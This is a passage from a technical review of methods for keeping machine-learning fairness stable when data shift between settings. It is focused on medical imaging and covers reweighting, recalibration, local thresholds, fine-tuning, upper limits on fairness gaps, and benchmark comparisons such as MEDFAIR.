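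minimize: classification loss + λ × [training gap + R(a) + R(b)]

At each training step, the program finds the direction in the weights that raises a group's average score fastest and moves the weights by ρ in that direction. It then calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This update leaves out some second-order terms to save time. The real shift also may not correspond to a weight change smaller than ρ.

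Jiang and colleagues tested small networks on the census income task. The table gives the gap between men and women in positive predictions, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | 2016 to 2018: accuracy | 2016 to 2018: gap | Michigan to California: accuracy | Michigan to California: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 3.26 | 75.6% | 5.22 |
| Penalty on the training gap only | 77.7% | 2.09 | 75.5% | 2.88 |
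| Adversary | 75.9% | 2.41 | 73.4% | 1.04 |
| Weight perturbation | 77.5% | 1.36 | 74.6% | 1.35 |

For shifts between years, weight perturbation gave the smallest gap with little loss of accuracy. For shifts between states, the adversary had a slightly smaller gap and was about a point less accurate, though the difference in gap is within the variation between runs. On a second task, predicting employment in California, weight perturbation had a gap of 0.44 points and an accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 0.42 points and 75.3% for the simple penalty. Ordinary training had a gap of only 0.73 points on that task, so there was little unfairness to remove.

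Weight perturbation's advantage over the adversary also shrank when Jiang and colleagues created larger shifts in the older Adult income data. With the mildest shift, the gap was 0.44 points for weight perturbation and 0.83 for the adversary. With the strongest, the adversary had the smaller gap, at 1.28 points compared with 1.75. They attribute this to the approximation, which assumes small changes.

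### Giving both groups the same curvature

Two groups can have the same loss on the training data and still differ in how quickly that loss rises when conditions change. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, try to make the loss rise equally fast for both groups. Moving a small distance d from a minimum raises the loss by about ½ × c × d², where c is the curvature. Suppose both groups have a loss of 0.30, but the curvature is 2 for group a and 10 for group b. A movement of 0.2 then raises the losses to 0.34 and 0.50, a gap of 0.16.

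For each training example, the method estimates the largest curvature in any direction:

C(x) ≈ ‖gradient after a small step h − gradient before it‖ / |h|

The method takes the step roughly in the direction of the gradient because earlier research found that this is often close to the direction of greatest curvature. The paper defines curvature with respect to the network's weights, but its formula adds the step to the input, which may be a notation error.

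The program then compares the curvatures in one group with those in the other, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The objective adds this to adversarial removal:

minimize: classification loss − α × adversary's loss + γ × curvature discrepancy

The adversary makes the groups more equal on the training data, and the last term is meant to keep them equal after a shift. In principle, a network could also satisfy the last term by becoming less stable for the group on which it had been more stable.

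Wang and colleagues trained networks on Adult, which contains census data from before 1996, and tested them on census data from 2014 and 2015. They added together the gaps between men and women in false positive and false negative rates.

| Training method | Before 1996 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.45 | 14.28 | 14.65 |
| Adversary on the representation | 11.96 | 13.95 | 14.80 |
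| Adversary on the prediction | 5.92 | 8.25 | 10.16 |
| Curvature matching | 4.77 | 6.33 | 8.20 |

Curvature matching had the smallest gap in all three periods, but its gap grew by 3.4 points between the original data and 2015, compared with 4.2 and 2.8 points for the two adversarial methods. Its advantage in 2015 is therefore partly due to its smaller gap on the original data. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 12.35 instead of 10.16 for the adversary on the prediction.

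The evidence for stability is better in CelebA, where the networks predicted gender from photographs of young people and the researchers compared people labeled "chubby" with everyone else. On photographs of older people, the gap rose from 31.0 to 35.9 points with an adversary on the representation, but only from 31.5 to 33.3 with curvature matching. Each test set had just 1,000 photographs. The paper gives accuracy only for the original test sets, so it is unclear whether the gaps stayed small because the predictions remained good for both groups.

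### Defining fairness as stability

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose that fairness itself means stability when the makeup of the population changes. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to 80% of group a and 40% of group b. If π is group b's share of the population, the overall rate of positive predictions is

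rate(π) = 0.8 × (1 − π) + 0.4 × π = 0.8 − 0.4π

As π goes from 0 to 1, the rate falls from 80% to 40%. This 40-point change is exactly the demographic parity gap, so a model satisfies demographic parity if and only if its overall rate does not depend on the mix of groups. The researchers prove a similar result for equal opportunity by changing the mix only among people whose true outcome is positive.

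This assumes that only group sizes change, and such a shift leaves the gap itself unchanged in any model. What the new method adds is control over the overall rate, which matters to a hospital that has a fixed number of follow-up scans. The developer chooses a target rate t and requires

average over π of [rate(π) − t]² ≤ δ

The left side is the variance of the rate plus the squared distance between its average and the target. In the example, if π is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and the target is 50%, the variance is 0.013 and the squared distance is 0.010. The model could reduce the total by treating the groups more equally or by moving its average rate from 60% toward 50%.

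Taturyan and colleagues train the model by drawing 30 values of π and fitting a logistic regression for each, weighting the training data so that group b's share is π. Among the combinations of these models that satisfy the requirement, they look for the one with the lowest estimated error. This is a convex optimization problem, so a computer can solve it reliably. The combined model's guarantee covers every mix of groups in the chosen range, but it can be loose. If the range is 10% to 90% and δ is 0.01, the guarantee allows the rate at either end to be 27 points from the target, even before sampling error. With δ = 0.0001, this falls to 2.7 points.

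In the main practical test, the researchers trained models on census income data from California and applied them to 11 other states. Their method kept the rate of positive predictions closest to the target in all 11. Two other fairness methods fell below the target in states with a larger share of white residents. The new method's rate also varied somewhat, since states differ in more than their racial makeup. On the Adult data, it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the researchers required demographic parity to hold closely. The researchers used logistic regressions, so their results don't show how well the approach suits deep networks.

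### Independent comparisons

Researchers who propose a method usually report that it beats the alternatives. For example, *FairREAD* was more accurate and fairer than every method it was compared with when networks trained on the CheXpert X-rays were tested on MIMIC. That test covered two of the four conditions, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, because some groups in MIMIC had too few cases of the other two.

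In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models to compare ten mitigation methods with ordinary training on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, eye scans, skin photographs and brain scans. The methods included group DRO, equal sampling, several kinds of adversarial removal, and sharpness-aware minimization, from which Jiang and colleagues took their shortcut for finding the worst weight change.

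No method was significantly better than ordinary training on the AUC of the worst-served group, the gap in AUC between groups or the overall AUC, whether tested on data from the training source or from elsewhere. Some methods ranked above ordinary training on data from the training source but below it on data from elsewhere. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and uses no information about groups, ranked highest for worst-group and overall AUC. It tended to improve predictions for every group but sometimes widened the gap between them.

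The result for new settings is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Zong and colleagues had only two pairs of collections to test: CheXpert and MIMIC, and brain scans from 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla scanners. One of the brain collections had just 110 scans. If they tested each pair in both directions for every recorded attribute, they had ten comparisons. With eleven methods, the standard formula for their statistical test requires a difference of nearly five places in average rank, so a method could be moderately better than ordinary training and still fail.

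Later work has produced similar results. A review of 63 studies by Xu, Li and colleagues, *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (2024), mentions another comparison, on chest X-rays, that also found no clear advantage for mitigation methods. *FairMedFM* (2024) covered 20 foundation models, 17 datasets and six mitigation methods, and found that mitigation was not always effective. Outside medicine, *Face4FairShifts* (2025) tested six recent methods on face images in several visual styles, holding back one style at a time for testing. This new dataset was harder for the methods than earlier face datasets.

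### Why papers and benchmarks disagree

Many papers test their methods on mild or artificial shifts. Wang and colleagues tested curvature matching on neighborhood crime data by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1. An adversarial method's gap stayed at exactly 39.84 points under one kind of noise. Jiang and colleagues created artificial shifts in the Adult data, which also had little effect on ordinary training. Its accuracy stayed at about 82.1% and its gap at about 15.2 points from the mildest shift to the strongest. Doing well in such tests doesn't show that a method is ready for a hospital where patients, scanners and diagnoses all differ.

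How well a method works also depends on the source of the bias. In Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers know the shortcut and can define the groups around it. Medical datasets can have small groups, unequal prevalence, wrong labels and several shortcuts at once. Zong and colleagues suggest that a method designed for one of these problems may fail when others are present, and that SWAD ranked well because it makes no assumption about the source of the bias.

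Tuning can change a method's result on the same dataset. On CelebA, it raised group DRO from 41.1% to 86.7%. It can also change the result for ordinary training, which reached 47.8% on CelebA in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison but 72.8% in Puli and colleagues' work. The higher figure is much closer to group DRO's 88.9%. A paper that tunes its own method more thoroughly than the alternatives will therefore exaggerate that method's benefit.

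Researchers also have to choose which of the many trained networks to keep. Suppose network A has an AUC of 0.90 for a large group and 0.80 for a small one, while network B has 0.88 and 0.86. A developer choosing by overall AUC will probably keep A, while one choosing by the AUC of the worst-served group (worst-group AUC) will keep B. Zong and colleagues compared three selection rules for networks with ordinary training. One rule excludes a network if another does better for at least one group and no worse for the others, then keeps the remaining network with the highest worst-group AUC. Its average rank for worst-group AUC was about 1.5, compared with about 2.5 for choosing by overall performance. This improvement was statistically significant, and the rule did not reduce overall AUC by a statistically significant amount.

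Changing the rule for selecting among trained networks can help the worst-served group more reliably than a special training method. If researchers select their own method's networks by worst-group performance and ordinarily trained networks by overall performance, part of the reported benefit comes from the selection. Sagawa and colleagues used the same rule for every method, so this does not explain the group DRO results.

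Finally, the studies use different measures. Zong and colleagues based their significance tests on the AUC. Yang and colleagues, whose results in new X-ray collections favored adversarial training, compared error rates at a threshold. Both results can be true, because a method may bring the groups' error rates closer together without ranking the patients in either group any better.

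## What can be done with data from the new setting?

A hospital with data from its own patients can correct a network for the shift that actually happened. The possible corrections depend on what the hospital has recorded. It collects images from the first day, but records of sex, age or race may be incomplete, and confirmed diagnoses can take months.

### Unlabeled inputs

Importance weighting makes the training data resemble the new setting by counting some examples more than others. The weight of a training example is

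w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

so an input that is three times as common in the new setting counts three times. The developer then trains the network on the weighted average penalty:

minimize (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The same weights can estimate error rates in the new setting without any new diagnoses. In the earlier scanner example, the network detected 90% of group b's sick patients on old scanners and 60% on new ones. The share of scans from old scanners fell from 90% to 10%. If sick and healthy patients use the scanners in the same proportions, a scan from a new scanner has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and one from an old scanner has a weight of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11.

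| Group b's sick patients in the training data | Old scanners | New scanners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Patients after weighting | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Detected after weighting | 90 | 540 | 630 |

The weighted true positive rate is 63%, which is correct for the next hospital, while the unweighted rate is 87%.

Barrainkua and colleagues describe two ways of using such weights for fairness. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou use them to estimate each group's true and false positive rates in the new population, then apply Hardt and colleagues' correction to the decisions. Their weights require group membership in the new data. Amanda Coston and colleagues' method needs only the inputs from the new data. It keeps the weights as close as possible to Q(x)/P(x) while meeting a fairness constraint on the training data, where group membership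 is known.

Weighted estimates become imprecise when the two populations barely overlap. In the example, 100 patients carry 90% of the total weight, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 123 equally weighted patients. (This number is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.) If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had been scanned on new machines, each would have a weight of 90, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 12 equally weighted patients. If none had been, P(x) would be zero for scans from new machines, and their weight would be undefined.

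For medical images, poor overlap is hard to avoid. Developers often estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell the two settings apart. Compton and colleagues found that networks can tell some X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. A classifier this good gives nearly every training image a weight close to zero, so the result depends on the few it mistakes for images from the new setting. Computing the weights from a network's representations instead may not help, because the hospital can usually be identified from those too.

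Havaldar and Chauhan (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, propose a method that avoids the problem of unstable weights and needs only a small set of unlabeled examples from the new setting. They add a weighted entropy term, which measures how uncertain the network's predictions are, to the usual penalty on the training data. They prove that the sum approximates the penalty in the new setting, and that the approximation does not depend on the variance of the importance weights. They designed the method partly for cases where one group's inputs shift much more than another's.

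All these methods assume that the same input implies the same probability of disease in both settings. Unlabeled images cannot show whether that is true.

### Equally stable predictions for every group

If the hospital also knows each patient's group, it can try to make the network equally reliable for every group on the new images. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, do this with altered copies of each image. A network that gives the same answer after someone crops or recolors an image may also cope with a new setting, if the settings differ in similar ways. The procedure is as follows:

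1. Copy the current network to act as a teacher, which labels the images from both settings. Keep only the labels it is confident about.
2. Alter each image at random, and penalize the network in training when its prediction for the altered image differs from the teacher's label.
3. Average this penalty separately for each combination of protected attribute and predicted label. Give more weight to combinations with fewer confident labels.
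4. Add the usual penalty for errors on the training labels, and an adversary that discourages the network from encoding the attribute.
5. After each pass through the data, make the improved network the new teacher.

The third step is new. FixMatch, an existing method, trains networks to be consistent but does not account for groups, so predictions can become stable for one group and remain erratic for another. An and colleagues weight the combinations so that one with 300 confident labels counts three times as much as one with 900.

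They also prove an upper limit on the equalized odds gap across the two settings together:

gap ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × R)

Here γ is the largest difference in the teacher's error rate between combinations, μ is how often the new network may disagree with the teacher, and R is the share, in the worst combination, of images whose predictions change under alteration. c measures how well the alterations link similar images within a combination. With c = 5, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.10 and R = 0.02, the gap is at most 12.5 percentage points. The proof requires the teacher's error rate to be below one third in every combination, which nobody can check without labels from the new setting.

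In the main experiment, the researchers trained networks to predict gender from one collection of face photographs (UTKFace) and tested them on another (FairFace). The gaps are between racial groups, in percentage points.

| Training method | Gap, UTKFace | Gap, FairFace | Accuracy, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 9.9 | 74.5% |
| Adversary that hides race | 2.4 | 9.8 | 74.4% |
| The same adversary, with FixMatch | 2.2 | 9.3 | 83.9% |
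| The same adversary, with balanced consistency | 2.6 | 5.7 | 85.5% |
| Another fairness method, with an adversary that hides the collection | 4.4 | 5.3 | 74.6% |

Consistency training made the networks much more accurate on the new photographs, but the gap shrank only when the researchers balanced this training across groups. The method in the last row had an equally small gap without consistency training, but its accuracy was 11 points lower.

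The gain in accuracy depends on which alterations are used. With only cropping and flipping, balanced consistency reached just 77.3% accuracy, with a gap of 4.3 points. On census data, the alterations were small random changes to people's entries, and a network trained on data from California became fairer in most other states but only slightly more accurate. A hospital would need alterations that imitate the differences between its scanners and the original ones without erasing signs of disease.

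### Aligning the two populations' representations

Stan and Rostami (2023), in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, use the same kinds of data but change the representation directly. In each training cycle, the network learns to predict the outcome from the labeled data, an adversary pushes it to remove information about people's sex from its representations in both settings, and a penalty moves the two settings' representations toward the same distribution.

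That penalty is the sliced Wasserstein distance. The program projects all the representations onto a random line, sorts the values from each setting, and averages the differences between values of equal rank. For example, if the values are 1, 2 and 4 in one setting and 2, 3 and 6 in the other, the differences are 1, 1 and 2, and the distance is 1.33. The program repeats this for many random lines and averages the distances.

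The researchers tested the method on extreme shifts. In one, the training data covered white people in the Adult income data with more than 12 years of education, and the new data covered non-white people with less than 12. With ordinary training, the gap between women and men was 34 percentage points in the rate of positive predictions and 53 in the true positive rate. Alignment reduced these gaps to 1 and 5 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for high earners and for everyone else, fell only from 63% to 62%.

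In another test, on people over 70 with little education, the gaps were again small, but balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing. On the smallest COMPAS dataset, balanced accuracy was 50% and the gaps were 100 points, which means the method flagged everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. Stan and Rostami attribute this failure to the small amount of data.

Differences in prevalence may also explain the low accuracy. In the first test, 47% of people in the training data were high earners, compared with 9% in the new data. If the representations had exactly the same distribution in both settings, the network would flag the same share of people in both. By the argument that Parikh and colleagues used for groups, its error rates in the two settings would then add up to at least 38 percentage points. Aligning whole populations is therefore a poor choice when prevalence has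 changed a lot.

### Correcting for prevalence in each group

Asiaee and Aryan's algorithm is designed for that case. It assumes that only prevalence has changed within each group, so each group's true and false positive rates stay the same. It needs no diagnoses from the new setting and has three steps.

**Estimate each group's prevalence.** Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of a group that the network flags gives the group's prevalence, p:

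p = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the true positive rate is 0.8, the false positive rate is 0.2 and the network flags 50% of the group, the estimated prevalence is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. The estimate is less reliable for a weak network, because its true and false positive rates are closer together. A one-point error in the share flagged changes the estimate by 1.7 points in this example, but would change it by 10 points if the two rates differed by only 0.1.

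**Correct the probabilities.** With p for the group's old prevalence and p′ for the new one,

new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)]

If prevalence rises from 30% to 50%, the odds are multiplied by 7/3, so a patient with a score of 0.40 now has a probability of 0.61.

To restore demographic parity, the program can reset each group's threshold. It picks a share of people to flag and finds the threshold that flags this share of each group. It tries several shares and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error. A group's error rate is p′ × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p′) × FPR, so the program can estimate the error rate without diagnoses too.

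In a simulation, prevalence changed from 30% to 50% in one group and from 50% to 30% in the other. The algorithm reduced the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0, but accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81% and the equalized odds gap rose from 2.9 points to about 15. Resetting the thresholds without correcting the probabilities did almost as well on demographic parity, with a gap of 2.3 points, because the correction does not change the order of the scores within a group. A threshold that flags 40% of the group therefore flags the same people with or without the correction. On the resampled Adult data, the algorithm reduced gaps of 15 to 22 points to between 0.4 and 1.3. In the simulation, about 500 unlabeled people per group were enough to bring the gap below 5 points.

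A hospital that wants equalized odds should therefore not reset its thresholds, since the criterion still holds if the assumption is right. It can still correct the probabilities that doctors see. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a system that predicts antibiotic resistance, offers the same correction in a web application where a hospital can enter its own resistance rate. The hospital then doesn't have to estimate prevalence from the network's predictions. However, the application corrects only for the hospital's overall rate, not for each group's.

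The algorithm can fail without warning if the appearance of the condition has changed as well. In the earlier example of a compound shift, prevalence in group b rose from 30% to 50% while new scanners reduced the true positive rate from 87% to 63%, and the network flagged 41.5% of the group. With the old true positive rate, the formula gives a prevalence of (0.415 − 0.2)/(0.87 − 0.2) = 32%, so the hospital would conclude that almost nothing had changed. The thresholds would still equalize the shares flagged, because the program sets them on the new data, but the network would keep missing many of the group's sick patients. An estimate below 0% or above 100% would show that something is wrong, but the estimate can be plausible, as it is here, even when the assumption fails. Asiaee and Aryan did not test the algorithm on data that violate the assumption.

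### Recalibration with a few labeled cases

With some confirmed diagnoses, a hospital can check the scores against what actually happened. The usual method, logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, fits two numbers:

log-odds of the new score = a + b × log-odds of the old score

The intercept a raises or lowers all the scores, and the slope b makes them more or less extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits a separate a and b for each diagnosis, and a hospital could do the same for each protected group.

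Recalibrating for the whole population can take very few cases. *MedJev* (2026) tests a model that makes medical predictions without training on the specific task. Its predicted probabilities of death in hospital were off by 0.286 on average, and recalibrating with 50 labeled patients reduced the error to about 0.03.

Fifty patients are far too few to recalibrate each group separately. A group that makes up a tenth of them would have five patients, and if 10% of patients die, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will die. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compares several levels of recalibration with 100 or 500 local cases, and counts an attempt as failed when every case in the sample has the same outcome. Tan and colleagues got mixed results when they recalibrated with 200 patients, which also suggests caution.

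When there are few cases from a group, simple calibration methods are safer. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reduced the calibration data for African faces to 5% of the original amount and measured the average squared error of the probabilities for that group. With Platt scaling, the error rose only from 0.0745 to 0.0753. With a more flexible method, it rose from 0.0745 to 0.0876. Another method had a lower error than Platt scaling with all the data (0.0659) but a higher error with 5% of it (0.0771).

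Better calibration does not necessarily reduce gaps in error rates. *KAISEN* (2026) recalibrated risk models for 16 diseases by group and then chose new thresholds, with three runs per disease. For diabetes, with boosted trees and groups defined by insurance type, recalibration raised the equalized odds gap from 0.60 to 0.68, and new thresholds then lowered it to 0.35. Across all the diseases, choosing new thresholds reduced the gap in all 48 runs, by 0.285 on average. As Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies, a hospital generally has to choose between equalizing calibration and equalizing error rates.

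### Local thresholds

Even a single new threshold for everyone can make a large difference. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) trained small neural networks to detect COVID-19 from the records of emergency patients at four groups of English hospitals. They set each network's threshold to detect 85% of infections where it was trained, then used the network at the other hospitals unchanged, with a local threshold, or after further training on local data. The table shows results averaged over the networks trained at other hospitals.

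| Hospitals | Detected, unchanged | Detected, local threshold | AUC, unchanged | AUC, further training | AUC, trained only locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

At Portsmouth and Birmingham, there was little sign in the AUC that the unchanged networks would miss about 30% of infections. Setting a local threshold fixed much of this but usually produced more false positives. Further training improved the AUC at every hospital, but Bedfordshire was the only one where it worked better than training only on local data. Bedfordshire had 1,177 patients, while the others had more than 10,000 each. The researchers did not compare groups of patients.

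Setting a threshold for each group takes many more labels. If the true positive rate is 80%, an estimate from 20 sick patients has a margin of error of about 18 points, and an estimate from 100 has a margin of about 8. If a group makes up 10% of patients and 10% of its members are sick, finding 100 sick members requires confirming diagnoses for about 10,000 randomly chosen patients, or about 1,000 if patients are chosen only from that group.

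For rare diseases, even this may be impractical. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) found that, for rare findings on chest X-rays, choosing thresholds with the groups in mind could reduce missed cases in some groups. Many cases still went undetected, so the paper recommends the approach for measuring fairness but not yet as a remedy.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training on local cases and changes some or all of the network's weights, so unlike recalibrating all patients together or changing one shared threshold, it can improve how well the network ranks patients. The number of local cases needed varies widely.

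At one extreme, *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) found that 5 to 10 labeled cases gave nearly all the available benefit. At the other, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) found that fine-tuning on very few images from a handheld scanner made measurements worse. Each doubling of the local data then reduced the error by about 0.75 mm, but the fine-tuned network never outperformed the original. The results probably differ partly because the first study updated only the last part of each network, which limits how much harm fine-tuning can do. The original network in the second study was also already close to the best accuracy that the reference measurements could show.

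Both tasks involve outlining or measuring something in an image, and a single labeled image contains a lot of information, whereas a diagnosis provides only one label per patient. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used data from 64 intensive care patients per task, half of them positive. With so few patients, one way of fine-tuning can seem better than another because of just one or two of them. The system checks whether the advantage remains when it leaves out each positive patient in turn, and if not, it relies more on a simple default. Its average AUC over six tasks was 0.701, compared with 0.656 for the best alternative, but the researchers also used this hospital's data to develop the system.

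Larger local samples give clearer benefits. In *PULSE-ICU* (2025), a network trained on one hospital's intensive care records had an average AUC of about 0.65 on data from other sources, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.20 to 0.25. Fine-tuning on 30% of the local data was better than training a new network on all of it for every outside dataset but one. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* describes three stages, based on linear models and boosted trees. A hospital with very few local patients should use the outside model unchanged, one with more should refit that model, and one with enough should train its own. The paper also cites a rule from a large intensive care network that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

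A small local sample is not guaranteed to help. *Rural Readiness* proves that, in the worst case, labeled examples from the new setting hardly reduce the amount of outside data needed until there are enough to learn from alone. With 1,000 candidate models, a tolerated error of 5 points and 95% confidence, that would be on the order of 4,000 examples. Fine-tuning often works with fewer because real hospitals are usually more alike than in the worst case.

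These results concern overall performance, which can improve even when performance on some categories gets worse. In *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, a separate network for a second hospital detected three types of lesion better than the first hospital's network did, but two types worse, and the paper describes those losses as clinically important. Performance could also get worse for some groups of patients. In a sample of 64, a group that makes up 10% of patients has about six members, so fine-tuning on the average penalty mostly fits the network to the other patients.

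### Practical obstacles

Many hospitals do not record the attributes that these methods need, or record different ones from the hospital that supplied the training data. Barrainkua and colleagues list eight combinations, based on whether the new data include outcomes, whether they include group membership, and whether the protected attribute is the same as in training. In 2022 they found no method for three of the four combinations without group membership. A network could guess the sex of most patients from their chest X-rays, but wrong guesses would distort the estimated gaps between groups, and patients may not have agreed to this use of their images.

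Group-specific thresholds can also raise legal problems. European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is worse treatment because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Separate thresholds may reduce indirect discrimination, but two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group, which resembles direct discrimination. Whether this is lawful depends on the country, the attribute and the type of decision. An and colleagues' method avoids separate thresholds because it needs group membership only during training.

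Adapting a network at each hospital also produces many versions, each of which needs its own test. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends that a new site first freeze the network, then use one set of patients for recalibration and choosing the threshold, and test the result once on a separate set. A hospital with 200 confirmed diagnoses may therefore have only 100 for the adjustment and 100 for the test, with perhaps ten patients from a small group in each. The hospital has to repeat the work when it replaces its scanners or the supplier updates the network. Small hospitals have the fewest cases to adapt with, so their only realistic options may be to use the network as supplied or share an adapted version with similar hospitals nearby.

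## Can unfairness in a new setting be predicted or detected?

Before a hospital uses a network, it is possible to calculate an upper limit on the fairness gap there, but only if someone first sets an upper limit on the shift. Once the network is in use, the hospital can measure the gap among its own patients, but for a small group this can take years.

### An upper limit on the gap

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how large a fairness gap can become if the data within each group change by no more than a stated amount. Their easiest result to derive is for demographic parity when only the prevalence, p, changes. As before, the network flags a share FPR + p × D of each group, where D is TPR − FPR.

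If prevalence in group a changes by at most B(a), the share flagged changes by at most B(a) × |D(a)|. The same holds for group b. In the worst case the two shares move apart, and the gap grows by the sum of the two changes:

gap in deployment ≤ gap in training + B(a) × |D(a)| + B(b) × |D(b)|

Suppose a network flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in both groups, so that D is 0.6, and both groups have the same overall flag rate in training. If prevalence can change by up to 10 percentage points in each group, each group's flag rate can change by up to 6 points, so the gap between them cannot exceed 12 points.

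| Change in prevalence, group a | Change in prevalence, group b | Actual gap | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 points | −10 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| +10 points | none | 6 points | 12 points |
| +10 points | +10 points | 0 points | 12 points |

The limit is exact when prevalence moves in opposite directions and much too high when it moves in the same direction. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of populations that respond to a model's decisions.

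A developer can also use the formula to calculate how much prevalence can change before the gap might exceed a chosen limit. The gap is guaranteed to be at most 5 points only if prevalence changes by no more than about 4 points in each group. Real differences are often much larger. The share of X-rays without findings differed by about 30 points between the Stanford and Boston collections. If each group's prevalence could change that much, the formula would guarantee only that the gap is at most 36 points.

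Another of their results covers covariate shift in the narrow sense, where only the mix of inputs changes, and uses importance weights, w. If s is the share of a group that the network flags in training, that share can change by at most

√[s × (1 − s)] × (standard deviation of w)

This is because the change equals the covariance between the weights and the network's decisions, and a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision.

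This limit can be very loose. Suppose the network flags 40% of a group, and the share of the group's scans that come from old scanners falls from 90% to 80%. The weights are 0.89 for old scanners and 2 for new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the limit is 16 points. The true change cannot be more than 10 points, because only a tenth of the scans have switched scanner type. If the share from old scanners falls to 10% instead, the formula gives 131 points, which is useless because no share can change by more than 100 points.

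Chen and colleagues tested both limits using linear classifiers, not deep networks, on census income data from about 1.6 million people, comparing women and men. When they applied a state's 2014 classifier to its 2018 data, the main change was in the share of high earners. The limit for changes in prevalence was higher than the real increase in the gap, but of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the inputs changed more than the outcomes did, and the limit for covariate shift was useful only for some choices of thresholds.

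The formulas require the size of the shift, but a developer usually doesn't know which hospital will buy the network next. A hospital may know how common a disease is in each group of its patients, but then it can directly calculate the new share flagged and doesn't need an upper limit. The limits are most useful to someone who knows only a plausible range, such as a developer who expects prevalence to be between 5% and 15% at most of its customers.

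The limits also require the right assumption about what has changed. Tests like those of Schrouff and colleagues can check this assumption, but only with data from the new setting. Chen and colleagues point out that if prevalence and images both change, a developer cannot simply add the two limits. The method therefore does not cover compound shifts, which seem to be the most common kind in medicine.

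### Good averages can hide failures

Without data from the next hospital, developers often choose the network that is most accurate on data from the training source. They have good reason to, because in many comparisons the networks that are more accurate in one setting are also more accurate in another. When one accuracy is plotted against the other, the points lie close to a line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Fairness is much less predictable, as Yang and colleagues found with their 3,456 X-ray networks, and even the accuracy pattern can be misleading.

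The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi said in the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the model that performs best on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The figures come from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025).

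For example, suppose network A is more accurate than network B at the first hospital. At the second hospital, A is correct for 92% of one group of patients and 70% of another, while B is correct for 80% of both. If 60% of patients are in the first group, A's average accuracy is 83% and B's is 80%. A is still more accurate on average, but it is less accurate for the 40% of patients in the second group.

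Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such patients in several collections. For chest X-rays, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train 1,800 networks on four collections from outside Boston to tell X-rays with a finding from X-rays without one, and measure each network's accuracy on new images from those collections.
2. Record which of 71,433 Boston images each network classifies correctly.
3. Use some of the networks to search for a set of Boston images on which higher accuracy at home goes with lower accuracy in Boston.
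4. Check the result with networks that played no part in the search.

The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 across all the Boston images, but −0.60 on a selected set of 55,000 images. For each collection, the table gives the largest set with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Task | New data | Number of examples | Largest set with a reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or no finding on a chest X-ray | Boston | 71,433 | 75% |
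| Toxic or acceptable online comment | Comments about other identities | 52,823 | 50% |
| Tumor or normal tissue | Another hospital | 146,722 | 40% |
| Type of wild animal | Another camera location | 6,122 | 25% |
| Type of object | Sketches | 3,929 | 6% |

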